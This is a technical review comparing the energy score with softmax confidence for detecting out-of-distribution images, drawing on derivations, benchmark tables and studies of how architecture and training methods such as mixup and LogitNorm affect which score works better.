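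The increases outweigh the decreases only if the labels agree with the classifier more often than its probabilities imply. If many training photographs had these same probabilities, and 84.4% of them were cats, 11.4% dogs and 4.2% horses, the changes would average zero. When a network can fit nearly all its training labels, training keeps producing a net increase, which shrinks as p_y approaches 1.

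This result covers only the training inputs. The model uses the same weights for every input, so a training step that raises the score of a cat photograph may also raise the score of an airplane photograph, and ordinary training has no step designed to lower the airplane's score again.

A second derivation concerns the arbitrary offset c(x). As the previous section explained, the gradients of the class weight vectors in a linear last layer sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average weight vector unchanged. Adding weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, therefore moves this average steadily towards zero. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step removes 0.005% of the average. About 61% remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000.

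The mean logit is the average weight vector multiplied by the features, plus the average of the class constants. As the average weight vector shrinks towards zero, the mean logit becomes nearly the same for every input, which rules out the kind of offset that made the airplane look more familiar than the cat. This argument applies only partly to optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, because the rescaled gradients no longer add up to zero.

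If the mean logit is the same for every input, the energy score is a constant minus the average of log p_i. It then consistently measures how unevenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes, but it contains no information about the input beyond those probabilities. The score is still not a density. The linear logits in the table have weights of 2 and −2, which average zero, so the mean logit is constant at −2, but the energy score still rises far from the data.

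### A reviewer's puzzle

If energy works because it follows density, a network trained to represent density should produce better energy scores than an ordinary classifier. Liu and colleagues compared the two, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and three OOD sets, including CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. The AUROCs were:

| OOD images | Joint energy model, density | Joint energy model, MSP | Ordinary classifier, energy score |
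|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 67% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| CelebA | 75% | 79% | 78% |

In the reviews published by the NeurIPS conference, which accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why the ordinary energy score did so much better than the joint model's density. The two formulas differ only by log Z, a constant, and adding a constant to every score does not change the AUROC. The reviewer was satisfied with the authors' reply on this point and raised their rating of the paper.

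Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of training the joint model. Grathwohl and colleagues report that training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with different settings. They also removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations. Removing it from an ordinary classifier increased the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.2% to 6.4%. The comparison between the two networks therefore does not isolate the effect of learning a density.

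Comparing scores from the same network avoids this problem, and density still does worse. On SVHN, the joint model's density reached an AUROC of 67%, while its MSP reached 89%. Grathwohl and colleagues also tested Glow, a generative model that computes the density of an image exactly, and it did even worse. Its AUROC on SVHN was 5%, which means that it gave the house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 image in about 95% of pairs.

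They suggest that density may be the wrong quantity in high dimensions. An image can have a high density but lie in a region so small that random samples almost never fall there. In such a region, the density should change rapidly from one image to the next. A score that penalises rapid change raised the joint model's AUROC on SVHN to 83%.

### Familiar features

The energy score's success can also be explained without reference to density. Training makes the network's features respond to patterns that help distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates the features less and produces smaller logits. Dietterich and Guyer use the term "familiarity hypothesis" for the general idea that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. The hypothesis also applies to softmax confidence, which *Familiarity-Based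 Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists among familiarity-based scores.

In the two-feature network from the first section, the airplane's features, 1 and 0.5, are half the cat's, 2 and 1. Halving the features halves every logit, which lowers the energy score from 4.170 to 2.464 and MSP from 0.844 to 0.629. Doubling the cat's features instead would raise the energy score to 8.021 and MSP to 0.980. Doubling them again would raise the energy score to 16.000, but MSP only to 0.9997. When the features are strong, MSP is too close to its maximum to vary much between inputs, while the energy score keeps growing roughly in proportion to the features.

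If this explanation is right, detection should also fail when an unfamiliar input contains familiar patterns. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

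Energy-type scores can detect unfamiliar inputs even when all feature vectors have the same length. In the network of Burapacheep and Li, every feature vector has length 1, yet their energy-type score outperformed earlier detectors in several settings of the OpenOOD benchmark. The score varies between inputs only with how closely their feature vectors point in the direction of a known class. Müller and Hein found that scaling features to equal length also helped detectors based on feature distance, whose performance had varied greatly between models. Differences in feature length may therefore help to identify unfamiliar inputs in some networks but make detection less accurate in others.

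### Far from the training data

An input very unlike the training data can still produce strong features. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

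Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α, the input never leaves its region again, and the logit of class i has the form

f_i(αx) = α × s_i + b_i,

where the slope s_i and the constant b_i no longer change. For almost every x, one slope is larger than all the others, provided no two classes have identical linear parts. The gap between the largest logit and the rest then grows without limit, and MSP approaches 1.

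In the same formula, the remainder R approaches 0 as α grows, so the energy score approaches the largest logit. The score grows without limit if the largest slope is positive and falls without limit if that slope is negative. If weight decay has removed the average weight vector, which is the condition that gives the energy score a stable meaning, the slopes add up to zero. The largest slope must then be positive, so the score rises far from the data. For example, with slopes of 3, −1 and −2 and no constants, the energy score is 3.02 at α = 1 and 30.00 at α = 10, while MSP rises from 0.976 to practically 1.

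Liu and colleagues cite this high softmax confidence as a reason to use energy instead, but the same objection applies to energy. Hein and colleagues point out that raising the softmax temperature cannot detect these inputs either, because the gaps between logits eventually become too large for any fixed temperature to offset.

They also note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have an upper limit. It matters more for inputs without such a limit, such as some sensor readings. The theorem also does not hold for every kind of classifier. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all logits approach 0, so MSP approaches 1/K and the energy score approaches log K.

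### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier is unsuited to OOD detection, whichever formula turns its outputs or features into a score. They object that logit-based scores measure uncertainty about the label, which is not the same as unfamiliarity.

In tests of 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and MaxLogit, the energy score and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) all averaged above 60%. Larger models did better but did not solve the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual thousand, FPR95 with MSP was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14, a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data. On photographs of striped textures, all the logit-based scores did about as well as chance.

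They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the OOD sentences came from image captions, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores. A random score would accept 95% of the OOD sentences, so none of the four did better than chance. The ImageNet result is poor but well above chance. MSP caught about a third of the OOD images while flagging 5% of the ID images, and a random score would have caught only 5% of the OOD images. A score can therefore measure something other than familiarity and still be informative, although these error rates are too high for an operator to rely on it alone.

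To estimate how well any detector could do with the same features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. A real detector would not have those OOD examples. Even with ViT-G/14, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and they call this error irreducible. The result applies only to linear detectors, and a nonlinear one might do better. But the logits are computed from the features, so neither MSP nor the energy score can recover a difference that the features lack.

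A perfect estimate of the ID density would not solve the problem either, because deciding whether an input is OOD requires comparing how probable it is among ID inputs with how probable it is among OOD inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true ID density ranks inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating lower numbers as more familiar gives 92.1%, because OOD inputs tend to be higher than ID inputs.

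They found a similar conflict in real features. They fitted a Gaussian model to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then made its description of the spread progressively cruder. As they did, the model fitted the ID data less well but got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

Density also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. Suppose a dataset contains as many dogs as cats, but the dogs come from 1,000 breeds and the cats from only 10. A model that has learned how common each breed is would rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat, even though dogs as a whole are as familiar as cats.

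Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also report that low density fails as a test in deep learning. They argue for likelihood ratios, which compare the probability of an input under two distributions. The bell-curve example needs this comparison, but it requires some assumption about the OOD inputs. Using the ID density alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, because the ratio would then give the same ranking as the density.

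*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the conceptual criticism but shows that faulty test data can also make detectors look bad. The OOD set of one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data, and removing that class raised an AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper describes the benchmarks used by Li and colleagues as clean, so it does not attribute their error rates to this fault.

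Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. This training can lead a network to learn features that its final labels do not require, such as those that distinguish dogs from cats when the classifier only needs to recognise cats.

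## Does energy beat softmax confidence on standard image benchmarks?

On standard image benchmarks, the energy score is somewhat better than softmax confidence at detecting images that are plainly unlike the training data. It has no consistent advantage on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, and on some networks it is clearly worse. The first results favoured energy more than later ones did.

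### The 2020 experiment

Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network with extra-wide layers, on CIFAR-10 and computed both scores from the same logits, without the fine-tuning that they tested separately. Their six OOD sets were textures, house numbers (SVHN) and four sets of scene photographs, including one of cropped LSUN images and one of resized LSUN images.

| OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
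|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the energy detector wrongly accepted a third of the OOD images and the MSP detector about half. This error rate (FPR95) was lower with energy on all six OOD sets. But energy's average AUROC was less than one percentage point higher than MSP's, and its AUROC was lower on SVHN and Textures. Its average AUPR was also slightly lower, at 97.83% compared with 97.92%.

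For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%, but most of this gain came from LSUN-Crop, where FPR95 fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. The average over the other five sets fell only from 83.19% to 81.26%, and FPR95 rose slightly on SVHN. AUROC improved on every set, from 75.53% to 79.56% on average. For a third network, trained on SVHN, energy was better on all six OOD sets by both measures, and the average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%.

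Liu and colleagues averaged each result over ten random batches of test images, but not over several trained networks. Their figures therefore do not measure how much the comparison would vary between training runs of the same network.

### Why FPR95 improved more than AUROC

Subtracting the AUROC from 100% gives the share of OOD images that score higher than an ID image, averaged over all ID images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this average was 9.10% with MSP and 8.12% with energy. FPR95 is the same share for a single ID image near the bottom of the ranking, the one whose score 95% of ID images match or exceed. It was 18 percentage points lower with energy than with MSP.

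If every ID image in the lowest-scoring tenth had improved by the same 18 points under energy and nothing else had changed, the AUROC would have risen by 1.8 points. It rose by 0.98, so the improvement was either confined to fewer images or partly offset by losses higher up the ranking.

On Textures, energy improved FPR95 by 6.5 points over MSP, but the average share of texture images that outscored an ID image rose from 11.50% with MSP to 14.78% with energy. The energy detector must therefore have let through more textures than the MSP detector at stricter thresholds, which accept fewer ID images.

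Energy should help most with ambiguous ID images, which often have the lowest MSP, because a close second class lowers MSP but raises the energy score. Many OOD images outscore these images on MSP, since MSP values for both ID and OOD images cluster at the high end of the scale, as the histograms of Liu and colleagues show. With energy, the ambiguous images can rank above OOD images that have smaller logits.

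The FPR95 gain should matter more than the AUROC to an operator who wants to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The CIFAR-10 results on SVHN and Textures suggest that the ranking of energy and softmax confidence may reverse for an operator who is willing to reject more familiar inputs.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and found that they used very different test sets. Some detectors had been trained or tuned on the same OOD images used for the final test. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore uses fixed test sets and provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. It also excludes OOD images that show a known class. For the CIFAR-10 tests, it excludes 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

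The benchmark excludes the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because resizing left obvious artefacts in the images. A detector can succeed on such a set by picking up these artefacts, which would not help it recognise a new kind of object. Energy did especially well on LSUN-Resize, one of the six sets in the 2020 experiment.

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps Textures, SVHN and Places365 from the six sets. On these three, the CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues had an average AUROC of 89.53% with MSP and 88.69% with energy, so energy's small AUROC advantage in 2020 came entirely from the other three sets. Energy still had a lower average FPR95 on the three retained sets, at 42.84% compared with 55.75% for MSP.

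Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, three times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full thousand classes (ImageNet-1K) they used a single ready-trained ResNet-50. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 87.58% | 90.73% | 91.21% |
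| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 80.91% | 77.76% | 79.77% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 82.50% | 90.13% | 90.86% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | 75.89% | 85.23% | 89.47% |

Energy scored higher than MSP on far-OOD images in all four cases, by 0.48 to 4.24 points. On near-OOD images it scored lower in three of the four, and all four differences were under one point. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-10, for example, energy's far-OOD result had a standard deviation of 0.92 points across the three training runs, about twice its lead over MSP. The largest gap, on ImageNet-1K, was measured on one network, using test sets grouped by difficulty.

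Still, the familiarity hypothesis would predict an advantage mainly on far-OOD images, since these activate the network's features least. The MaxLogit results support this explanation. MaxLogit's far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 89.57%, practically the same as energy's, so the remainder R contributed nothing to the gain over MSP on this network.

Adjusting the softmax temperature can also provide part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested MSP with a temperature fitted to make the probabilities better calibrated, or closer to the classifier's actual accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, this raised the far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 87.56%, closing more than half of the gap with energy, and raised the near-OOD AUROC to 77.14%, above that of energy. On ImageNet-200, MSP with a fitted temperature was 1.19 points better than energy on near-OOD images and 0.04 points worse on far-OOD images.

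Which score does better can depend on the OOD images, as Zhang and colleagues found in a small side experiment. They applied MSP and energy to a network that estimates a person's age from a face photograph by giving a probability to each age from 0 to 100. When the OOD images were textures, the AUROC was 58.35% with MSP and 45.30% with energy, which is worse than chance. With scenes, MSP was worse than chance at 39.73%, and energy reached 63.65%.

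### Familiar objects in unfamiliar styles

In all these tests, the ID images look much like the training images. In real use, a photo may be out of focus or someone may upload a drawing. Full-spectrum detection adds such images of known classes to the ID test images, so a detector scores worse if it rejects them.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced this setting with three benchmarks. In the one for everyday objects, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 should also accept corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The results were:

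| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 71.55% | 65.91% | 88.83% | 82.71% |
| Far-OOD | 72.27% | 67.01% | 88.63% | 80.96% |

Energy had the better FPR95 and the worse AUROC, as it did on SVHN and Textures in 2020. But here both detectors misclassified more than 80% of the OOD images as familiar, so neither would be of much use at that threshold. Energy's far-OOD advantage in AUROC also disappeared, possibly because blur and noise weaken the features of familiar objects too, and energy is directly sensitive to the smaller logits that result.

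The benchmark for digits was harder still. A small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, should also accept digits from scanned post and photographed house numbers, which make up 78% of the ID test images. Without these additions, MSP separated digits from near-OOD images (letters and items of clothing) with an AUROC of 96.06%. With them, the AUROC was 36.12% for MSP and 31.56% for energy. Values this far below 50% mean that the detectors usually scored a letter or a shoe in the style of MNIST as more familiar than a real digit in another style.

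On the third benchmark, chest X-rays from several hospitals, energy had a much higher AUROC than MSP (45.47% against 21.70% for near-OOD images, and 53.20% against 29.73% for far-OOD), but it was still close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors based on a classifier's outputs rely too heavily on changes in appearance.

OpenOOD v1.5 includes a larger full-spectrum test for ImageNet, which adds images with 15 types of corruption, artistic renderings such as drawings, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. With the same ResNet-50 as before, the AUROC of MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79% for near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 72.32% for far-OOD images. Most of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images.

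They argue that a detector should accept these images because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog, and because rejecting them wastes the classifier's ability to handle new conditions. But the classifier often mislabels them. Adding the altered images reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy on ID images from 76.18% to 54.35%, so a detector that accepted every ID image would pass on a wrong label almost half the time. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might prefer a detector that flags many of the altered images, even though it would do badly on a full-spectrum test.

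*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies severe corruption to both the ID and OOD test images, so a detector cannot tell the groups apart by image quality alone. Its baselines include MSP and energy.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer papers mostly use MSP and energy as baselines for their own methods. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took their baseline figures from OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the project's online leaderboard. The networks are ResNet-18s and the test sets are those of OpenOOD v1.5. The FPR95 values were:

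| Training data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.17% | 61.34% | 31.72% | 41.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.80% | 55.62% | 58.70% | 56.59% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.82% | 60.24% | 35.43% | 34.86% |

On CIFAR-10, energy appears to be much worse than MSP, but it was much better in the 2020 figures. The two sets of figures probably use opposite conventions for FPR95. Xu and Yang give the same definition as Liu and colleagues, but Gursoy and Mansard explain that OpenOOD's software computes the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

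Energy would do well on the 2020 version and badly on OpenOOD's if it raised the scores of ambiguous ID images but also gave very high scores to a few OOD images, as it seems to have done with textures in 2020. This would reconcile the results, although the networks and most of the test sets also differ. The 2020 version is more relevant to someone who sets the threshold on ID data, as is usual.

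Another comparison does not fit the pattern of an advantage only on far-OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked more than a dozen scores and tested which were statistically indistinguishable from the best. They used a VGG-13 (an older convolutional design) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained or fine-tuned both networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

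On the VGG-13, energy and MaxLogit were consistently in the top group for near-OOD images. For more distant images, scores based on the geometry of the features tended to do better. On the transformer, the best-performing scores were one based on gradients and one based on how well a simplified model could reconstruct the features.

Part of the disagreement with OpenOOD may come from differences in method. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier judged detectors by the errors that remain as the system accepts more inputs, rather than by AUROC, and they left out ID images that the classifier got wrong. Leaving these out should, if anything, have helped MSP, which tends to give them low scores. They also used features from a separate image-text model to group the OOD sets by distance from the training data, and they included the resized LSUN images that OpenOOD had dropped. Belonging to the top group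 is also a relative result, and it doesn't show how much energy and MSP differed.

The largest differences appear when the test images stay the same and the network changes. Gursoy and Mansard compared four networks that classify the thousand ImageNet classes, using the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5. Two are convolutional (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two are transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Their AUROCs, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups, were:

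| Network | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.63% | 82.68% |
| RegNet | 87.13% | 92.09% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.78% | 70.70% |
| Swin-T | 81.53% | 77.27% |

Energy led by 2 and 5 points on the convolutional networks and trailed by 9 and 4 points on the transformers. With ViT-B/16, an energy detector set to catch 95% of the OOD images would wrongly flag 89.27% of the ID images, compared with 66.76% for MSP.

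## Why does the better score change from one trained model to another?

MSP treats a large remainder R as a sign of unfamiliarity, whereas the energy score adds R to the largest logit. The better choice therefore depends on how a network's lower logits respond to unfamiliar inputs, and networks built for the same task differ in this respect. Shijo and colleagues compared six ready-trained networks that classify the thousand ImageNet classes. Averaged over six OOD sets, the results were:

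| Network | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% | 75.70% | 73.90% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% | 77.64% | 83.61% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.76% | 55.93% | 63.70% | 81.87% | 75.96% |
| ViT | 45.21% | 39.92% | 40.86% | 85.85% | 81.38% |
| Swin | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% | 83.68% | 82.18% |
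| Eva | 40.88% | 36.63% | 34.78% | 87.98% | 86.92% |

MSP had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and Eva, and MaxLogit on the other three. MSP had a higher AUROC than energy on every network except MobileNetV3.

The type of architecture does not explain these differences. Energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on all three transformers (ViT, Swin and Eva) but on only one of the three convolutional networks. Gursoy and Mansard compared AUROCs and found nearly the opposite, with energy ahead on convolutional networks and behind on transformers. In their tests, energy led on a ResNet-50, and ResNet-50d is a slightly modified version of that network.

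### The level of the lower logits

Shijo and colleagues attribute the differences to the sign each score gives the logits below the largest. A positive sign suits MobileNetV3 and a negative one suits ResNet-50d, while Swin does best with a score that leaves these logits out.

An invented example with a thousand classes shows how this can happen. In both networks below, the largest logit is 10 for a familiar input and 9 for an unfamiliar one, and the other 999 logits are equal to one another. The networks differ only in whether those 999 logits rise or fall when the input is unfamiliar.

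| Input | Largest logit | Other logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, familiar | 10 | 2 | 0.749 | 10.29 |
| Network A, unfamiliar | 9 | 4 | 0.129 | 11.05 |
| Network B, familiar | 10 | 4 | 0.288 | 11.25 |
| Network B, unfamiliar | 9 | 2 | 0.523 | 9.65 |

Energy ranks the two inputs wrongly on network A, and MSP ranks them wrongly on network B. MaxLogit ranks them correctly on both networks, but energy separates them by a wider margin on network B (1.60 versus 1).

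In real networks, some of the lower logits may rise while others fall. Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's logits by size and tested every rank as a separate score. On ResNet-50d, the second-largest logit hardly distinguished ID from OOD images, but the 190th, 350th and 900th did so about as well as the largest. On Eva, the 190th and 900th were useful, but the 350th was not.

They therefore built a score that adds or subtracts only the most informative tenth of the ranks, chosen separately for each network. Its average FPR95 over the six networks was 47.78%, compared with 54.51% for MaxLogit, 56.40% for energy and 58.30% for MSP. The lower logits carry useful information, but neither MSP nor energy can adjust how it uses them for each network.

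### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of architecture by testing 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. These included altered training images, adversarial training, learning from unlabelled images before fine-tuning, and modern recipes that combine several techniques for higher accuracy. None of the models had been tuned for OOD detection. The researchers applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each model and used eight OOD sets, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate sensor failures.

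Detection first improved with classification accuracy and then got worse. Among models less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), the more accurate ones tended to detect OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. At or above that level the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. This is a weak trend, but some popular recipes did far more damage than it suggests:

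| Training | Accuracy | FPR95, average of 21 detectors | FPR95, MaxLogit on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 42.05% | 30.62% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 52.89% | 57.70% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 58.89% | 70.93% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 62.90% | 77.52% |

MixUp blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with label smoothing and other techniques. The last column uses iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, as the OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD's software, so each FPR95 value is probably the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

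Training can improve both accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. A model trained with AugMix, which combines several distorted versions of the same image, reached an accuracy of 77.63% and an average FPR95 of 40.78%, both better than the original model's.

The study also measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each factor. The category of OOD images accounted for 34%, the choice of model for 10% and the choice of detector for 7%. The interaction between model and detector accounted for another 21%, meaning that some detectors suited some models and not others. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to about a third. A detector's result on one model is therefore weak evidence about how it will rank on another.

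Krumpl and colleagues give figures for each recipe for MaxLogit, but not for MSP or energy. MaxLogit is a good substitute for energy when R is small, but R cannot be small for TorchVision 2. That model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, is 41%. Its accuracy is 81%, so overconfidence could explain at most 19 points of that gap, and the model must be badly underconfident. Its average MSP is probably near 0.4, which corresponds to an R of about 0.9.

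### Large logits and compressed logits

Ordinary training keeps enlarging the logits even after the network has learned the right labels. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains this by splitting the list of logits into a length and a direction. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 changes only the length. The predicted class stays the same and its probability rises, so the loss falls whenever the prediction is correct. Doubling the cat photograph's logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, reduces the loss from 0.170 to 0.021.

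Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average length of its logit vector grew during training for both CIFAR-10 images and photos of house numbers. This growth pushes MSP towards 1 for both kinds of image, which leaves MSP less range than energy for telling them apart.

Compressing the logits has the reverse effect. Dividing every logit by 10 produces the same rankings as setting the temperature to 10, and at high temperatures MSP tends to improve while energy tends to get worse. Training methods that compress logits should therefore favour MSP, although they rarely shrink every logit by the same factor.

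**Mixup** compresses logits by splitting the labels. If a training image is 60% cat and 40% dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives those classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which puts the cat logit only 0.41 above the dog logit.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compares the two scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup. With ordinary training, the average AUROC over six OOD sets was 93.41% for MSP and 94.53% for energy. With mixup, it fell to 87.82% for MSP and 83.48% for energy, so MSP became the better score, even though classification accuracy rose slightly. In tests where the unknown images were held-out classes, mostly from the same dataset or a closely related one, energy stayed ahead with mixup (90.59% against 89.11%), and neither score's AUROC changed by more than about 0.3 points. It is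 therefore worth testing MSP on a model trained with mixup, but MSP will not always be better.

**Label smoothing** lowers the correct class's training target slightly from 100% and divides the difference among all the classes. For example, spreading 10% evenly over 1,000 classes gives targets of 90.01% for the correct class and 0.01% for each of the others. The training loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 9,001, or about 9.1, so training shrinks any larger gap towards this value.

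Label smoothing alone gives no clear reason to prefer either score. If the mean logit is constant and all logits except the largest are equal, inputs differ only in the gap between the largest logit and the rest, so MSP, MaxLogit and energy rank them identically. Krumpl and colleagues tested label smoothing as part of larger training recipes, so their results do not isolate its effect.

**Adversarial training** uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network. The network has to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of a training image, which discourages large differences between logits. Krumpl and colleagues say these models have compressed logit margins and lower accuracy. In one series of models, accuracy fell from 73.22% to 56.15% when the maximum change was increased from 0.5 to 5, and the average FPR95 over all detectors rose from 48.06% to 71.33%.

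MSP was among the detectors whose performance changed most with accuracy in this range. The high-temperature argument for preferring MSP to energy here depends on the network still separating the classes well, but strong adversarial training also weakens that separation.

### Logit normalisation

LogitNorm, a method from Wei and colleagues, directly prevents logits from growing during training. It divides the logits by their length and by a constant τ before applying softmax and cross-entropy. The loss then depends only on the direction of the logits, so the network cannot reduce the loss by making the logits larger.

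The constant has to be small. The normalised logits have length 1/τ, so the correct class can only be so far ahead of the rest, and with K classes the loss cannot fall below

log(1 + (K − 1) × exp(−2/τ)).

For ten classes and τ = 1, this minimum is 0.797, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives the normalised logits a length of 25 and lowers the minimum to almost zero.

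After training, MSP is calculated from the unnormalised logits. In one example, a network trained with cross-entropy gave both a familiar and an unfamiliar image an MSP of 1.0, while a network trained with LogitNorm gave them 0.66 and 0.14 respectively. LogitNorm training lowered the average FPR95 for MSP across the six OOD sets that Liu and colleagues used in 2020, from 49.52% to 15.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.82% to 58.49% on CIFAR-100. On Liu and colleagues' ordinary networks, energy had an FPR95 of 33.01% for CIFAR-10 and 73.60% for CIFAR-100. Changing the training therefore reduced FPR95 more than switching from MSP to energy did.

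Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector. In line with the familiarity hypothesis, feature vectors tend to be shorter for OOD inputs, so their logits are smaller and MSP is lower. This helps to explain why the unnormalised logits work so well.

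Their results, from the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets, are less favourable for near-OOD images. The AUROCs of MSP were:

| Training data | Near-OOD, cross-entropy | Near-OOD, LogitNorm | Far-OOD, cross-entropy | Far-OOD, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 90.73% | 96.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 78.47% | 77.76% | 81.53% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 82.66% | 90.13% | 93.04% |
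| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | 74.62% | 85.23% | 91.54% |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection in all four cases, and each time MSP with LogitNorm did better than energy did on the ordinary network in OpenOOD's results. Near-OOD detection improved only on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues attribute the method's limits to features that collapse towards zero and into a few directions. They replace the length in the loss with the average distance to the boundaries between classes. On ImageNet-1K, this raised MSP's AUROC to 76.88% for near-OOD images and 93.19% for far-OOD images.

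LogitNorm also has drawbacks. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.06% to 94.30% after 100 rounds of training, and the calibration error of the unnormalised probabilities was 58.7%, compared with 3.3% for cross-entropy. With an error this large, an operator can no longer read MSP as the chance that the answer is right, even though it ranks images well.

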